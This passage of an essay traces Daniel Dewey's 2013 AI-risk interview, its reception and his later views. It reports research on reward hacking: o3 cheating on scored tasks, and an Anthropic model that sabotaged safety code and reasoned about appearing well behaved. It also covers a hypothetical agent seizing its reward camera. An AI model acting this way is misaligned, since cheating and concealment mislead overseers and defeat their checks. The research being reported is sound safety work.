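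Alexander Turner, who had led the 2021 work on power-seeking, argued in 2022 that this difference undermines the usual story. If a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish, going to it and putting it away. The robot may end up caring about rubbish, or about nothing very coherent, without caring about the reward. Training would reinforce seizing the reward only if the robot seized it during training. By this argument, Dewey's oracle might simply have come to like solving engineering problems.

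Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, for sufficiently advanced agents that plan to maximise reward. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations, that its reward depends on the number on the box or that it depends on the number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a different number in front of the camera. Once it learns that its reward depends on what the camera sees, it has a reason to control the camera and keep everyone else away from it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, summarise the result for AIXI, which would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it. Partly for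 this reason, they extend the model to agents with a much wider range of utility functions.

The two arguments are compatible. Cohen and his colleagues start with an agent that plans to get reward, while Turner doubts that training usually produces one. Dewey's machine is such an agent because he stipulates that its goal is button presses. Whether his story also fits the systems that companies build depends on what training does in practice. Some evidence about that now comes from reward hacking, in which a system gets the reward without doing the intended task.

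METR (2025), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1%). METR suspected that the rates differed mainly because o3 could see exactly how the research tasks would be scored. When METR asked the model ten times whether such cheating was what the user intended, it answered no every time.

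So o3 understood the task and cheated anyway, which supports Dewey's point that knowing what people want is not the same as having it as a goal. The cheating is weaker evidence that o3 wanted reward, because a high score on these tests brought it nothing, and it may have kept a habit that had been rewarded in training. It also cheated when it saw an opportunity rather than waiting until it was powerful, and METR caught it.

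*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to behave badly in unrelated situations. It tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well behaved in about half of its answers. This behavior is closer to that of Dewey's oracle than anything METR saw, although the model was weak and the researchers could read its reasoning.

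The same team then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated just as much, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. A machine that only wanted reward would have had little reason to change, since cheating brought just as much reward as before. The result better fits Turner's view that what a system learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded behaviour meant in the setting where the system learned it. It also means that training on a badly designed reward can produce a model that conceals its aims, even if reward isn't one of them.

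## How the essay spread, and how sure Dewey was

Dewey hedged the early steps of the button story, saying that the machine "might" think of better ways to get presses and that "maybe" it would supply a gene sequence for people to print. He mostly stopped hedging when he described what the machine does once it has nanomachines, which is to convert much of the Earth. Andersen asked him whether artificial intelligence was the most severe near-term threat to humanity. Dewey replied that people tend to think of AI as something like a new plastic or a new power plant, and don't understand how transformative it could be. He wasn't sure that it was the biggest risk: "I would say it's a hypothesis we are holding lightly."

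These answers are consistent. Dewey was confident about what a superintelligence would do with most goals, but he left open how the danger compared with, say, an engineered plague. He also gave no date, or none that Andersen printed, and came closest to discussing timing in a story about Pac-Man.

### The program in the corn maze

Andersen asked whether Geoffrey Hinton's recent breakthrough in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, worried Dewey. Dewey called such research important but said "the really impressive stuff is hidden away inside AI journals." His example, in Andersen's retelling, was a University of Alberta program that had learned to play Pac-Man from inside a three-dimensional maze, without the usual view from above. Nobody told it the rules, and its makers punished it when a ghost caught it. Dewey said this would have been unheard of a few years earlier,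 and that "little sparkles of generality" were starting to appear.

The best match is a program that Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. An earlier version of the paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), describes the Pac-Man test. The program has no map and learns only four things at each step: whether there are walls around it, whether it can see a ghost or food in each direction, whether it can smell food nearby, and whether a power pill is in effect. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost catches it. It learns from its own history to predict what will follow each action. Before moving, it simulates 500 four-step futures to estimate which action will bring the most reward.

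Two details don't fit. The maze is a flat grid of 17 by 17 squares, not three-dimensional, and the published paper lists its authors in Australia and at MIT, not at Alberta. But the paper's first author, Joel Veness, had moved to Alberta by July 2012, five months before Andersen's visit, when *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) listed him at the university. A maze seen from the inside could also easily have become three-dimensional in conversation. The identification is therefore likely, but nothing from Dewey or Andersen confirms it.

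If it is right, the example meant more to Dewey than Andersen's readers could have known. The program roughly approximates AIXI, the mathematical model from which Dewey took the reward-maximising agent in his 2011 paper. He was looking at a small working version of the kind of machine he thought would clash with people. This may be why it impressed him more than deep learning, which Andersen had introduced as a technique for computer vision and speech recognition.

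The same program also learned noughts and crosses and a form of poker with three cards, but its abilities were limited. It needed about five million cycles of play to get close to perfect at the poker, and its makers changed settings from game to game, such as how much of its past it took into account. The Conversation's *To create a super intelligent machine start with an equation* describes the work as "at a toy stage", but calls it remarkable that a single agent could learn so many games.

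In hindsight, Hinton's work deserved more of Dewey's attention, since deep learning became the basis of today's leading systems. But researchers soon combined the two lines of work. In 2015 a team at the AI company DeepMind, including Veness and Marc Bellemare, used deep networks and reinforcement learning to play dozens of Atari games.

### What readers took from it

The button story travelled furthest in Dewey's own words through the blog kottke.org. Its post *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* reprinted the story at length, with his name, and called it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months". (The post also recommended watching goats that yell like people, as a way to cheer up afterwards.)

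Other sites left out either Dewey's name or his caution. io9 quoted only Andersen's prose. Quartz's *Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct* shortened the button story and attributed Dewey's sentences about converting the Earth to Bostrom. It also listed nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI "in increasing order of existential dread", much as io9 had ranked AI above nuclear war and global warming.

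Neither ranking is in the essay. Andersen does write that nuclear weapons won't be the most dangerous technology, but he doesn't discuss global warming. Putting AI first is closer to Bostrom's view than to Dewey's. In Andersen's 2012 interview in The Atlantic, which kottke.org excerpted in *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, Bostrom said that the biggest existential risks come from future technological capabilities and gave machine intelligence as his first example.

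Many people who recommended the essay cared more about its other subjects than about AI. Centauri Dreams put AI aside "for today at least" and wrote about the lack of any sign of alien civilizations. It concluded that humanity needs colonies away from Earth, partly so that some people would survive runaway AI. Colonies would be little help against Dewey's machine, which plans ahead for the expansion of the Sun and could presumably reach Mars. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, highlighted the risks from human technology and the trillions of future lives that extinction would prevent. Afflictor's *As The Dinosaurs Discovered, Our Solar System Has Its Own Dangers* quoted the passage on exploding stars. One recommendation, written for people who already knew the arguments, called the essay perhaps the best introduction to existential risk for a general audience.

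In May, The Teeming Brain's *Recommended Reading 40* (2013) singled out the essay's pages on AI for making dangers that sound like science fiction clear and accessible. But the extract it printed below that praise was entirely about Bostrom and his institute.

Some readers dismissed the dangers as science fiction. Two days after publication, a thread titled *Is artificial intelligence more a threat to humanity than an asteroid?* (2013), almost the same headline as io9's, began on the discussion site MetaFilter. An early commenter called the AI argument "a tired SF cliche masquerading as deep philosophical insight". Another reader, aged 51, pointed to the brain's energy efficiency and expected AI comparable to humans to remain fiction for the rest of his life.

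A more careful commenter objected that the essay skipped all the steps before an all-knowing oracle. The commenter argued that people would first build programs that model the world without making plans, then general intelligences less capable than humans, and would learn a lot along the way. This was a good point, and Dewey's story doesn't address it. People did get years of experience with weaker general systems, some of which cheated clumsily enough to be caught. Whether that experience is enough depends on how well its lessons apply to much stronger systems.

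Someone else in the thread feared instead that an employer could buy any number of clever workers who had no qualms. The machine in that scenario does exactly what its owner wants. Dewey doesn't mention this danger in *Omens*, but four years later he put it near the top of his list.

### How much the essay mattered

The institute called the essay "very popular" in its notice and mentioned kottke.org and the Long Now Foundation, but it gave no figures, so the number of readers is unknown. Kottke.org had linked to the Atlantic interview only the week before, and io9 had covered it too, in *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, so the essay did not introduce this audience to Bostrom. *Omens* mainly added Dewey's examples.

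The essay's comparison between people and ants can be traced into the academic literature. Petersen writes that it is common in work on superintelligence and "goes back at least as far as Daniel Dewey in Andersen (2013)". Petersen is wise to say "at least", because writers had compared people to insects long before 2013, and it would be surprising if nobody had applied the idea to machines. Stephen Hawking used a very similar example, about an anthill in the way of a hydroelectric project, in answers to readers on Reddit in 2015, but the similarity doesn't show where he got it.

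The same paper also suggests that the essay's influence was limited. Petersen credits the essay with a comparison, but refers readers who doubt the danger to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He lists three shorter introductions on the web for those without time for the book, and *Omens* isn't one of them. In 2021 a beginner's guide to Bostrom's ideas still pointed to a profile in Aeon, but as a source on his life.

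*Superintelligence* reached far more people than the essay and worked the argument out at length. The New Yorker's long profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), begins with the book's success. The profile's first section is called "Omens", which may be a nod to Andersen or a coincidence. After 2014, it is hardly possible to separate the essay's influence on readers from that of the book and its publicity. The essay probably helped prepare an audience, but there is no good evidence that it changed what researchers or governments did.

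### Dewey in Vienna

Dewey soon addressed the public himself, speaking at TEDxVienna on 2 November 2013, as the Future of Humanity Institute announced. His subject was the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability that might begin once machines can do AI research, with each machine designing a better successor. The talk explained how a superintelligent machine might come about, whereas *Omens* starts with one that already exists.

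Dewey thought there was a threshold below which improvements shrink away and above which they compound. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign raises a system's ability by 10 points. If each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain will never exceed 20 points. If each is 1.2 times the previous one, the tenth redesign alone will add about 52. Nobody knew which case was closer to the truth. In the talk, which VoiceTube has captioned, Dewey compared the intelligence explosion to a particle that physicists have reasons to expect but haven't found. He also admitted that he had more or less ignored the argument when he first heard it.

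A comparison with microorganisms replaced the one with the builder and the ant colony. Microorganisms push towards a result of their own, more copies of themselves, and a small release can become a pandemic. Dewey thought very advanced AI could be similar, since it would copy itself to other computers and gather resources to make sure its task got done. The new comparison also includes the risk that one careless group could endanger everyone, however careful the others were, which the earlier one leaves out.

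Dewey went further than in the essay when he said that nobody had yet devised a task that would be safe to give such a machine. But this claim is easier to defend than the one about "most motivations", because it covers only the tasks people had thought of, and a better idea could overturn it. He told the audience that disaster was "not inevitable". One option was not to build such machines, but he thought this would take exceptionally good cooperation between governments, companies and research groups.

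### From arguing to funding

By 2017 Dewey was in charge of grants on the risks of advanced AI at the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) finally gave a probability and a date, putting the chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 at more than 10%. He meant AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. His employer shared the estimate, which came partly from conversations with AI researchers. The claim was modest, since it left room for a nearly 90% chance that nothing of the kind would happen by then. He thought it was enough to act on, because few other funders were interested and money would make the most difference if the change came early.

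Dewey now divided the danger into two kinds of risk. Misalignment risks arise when people can't make powerful systems reliably do what their operators intend, and the machines he described in *Omens* are extreme examples of this. Strategic risks come from how governments and companies respond to the prospect of such systems. They might race each other, start a war to prevent a rival from getting ahead, or use a lead to take a larger share of the world's power and resources. The two kinds are connected because a developer in a race has less time and money to spend on safety. Dewey discussed the strategic risks first because he thought his audience, the effective altruism community, had neglected them.

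Dewey had become less certain about misalignment. Some researchers told him that the problem would be solved in the ordinary course of making AI useful, while others saw many open questions and wanted to start "yesterday". Dewey said his organisation was "highly uncertain" about how hard it would be. He had sounded more certain in *Omens*, where he told Andersen that most goals, fully realised, are incompatible with human existence, but he wasn't retracting that claim. It concerns what would happen if a superintelligence had such a goal, whereas his later uncertainty was about how hard it would be to give it a better one.

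Dewey kept much of his old argument but put it in new terms. He still thought it would be bad if people could build only systems that pursue easily measured goals, and one of his examples was reward arriving through a particular channel, as in the button story. He wanted systems that learn what people value and act cautiously while they are unsure, much like the value learner he described in 2011. He also worried that a system might behave very differently in the world from how it had behaved in training but, unlike in the button story, he did not assume that it was waiting for a chance to do so.

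More surprisingly, he was enthusiastic about joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind in which people rate a system's behaviour and it learns from the ratings. This looks much like pressing a button when the oracle gets an answer right. Dewey presumably saw the ratings as evidence of what people value, as a value learner would, but he didn't discuss in the talk whether a system trained this way might come to pursue high ratings for their own sake.

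Dewey planned to build up a field of experts before anyone urgently needed them. He knew roughly how to do this for technical research, and the organisation had made large grants to groups led by Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. He admitted that the organisation wasn't sure where to find the right people for strategy. When someone asked about slowing AI down, he answered that funders like his had no good way to do it, and that safety research needs fairly capable systems to work on anyway.

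Dewey later left his post as a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, which then recommended a $175,000 grant to him for an AI alignment project. He planned to summarise existing research and look into projects that might be worth doing, so that junior researchers could see where to start.
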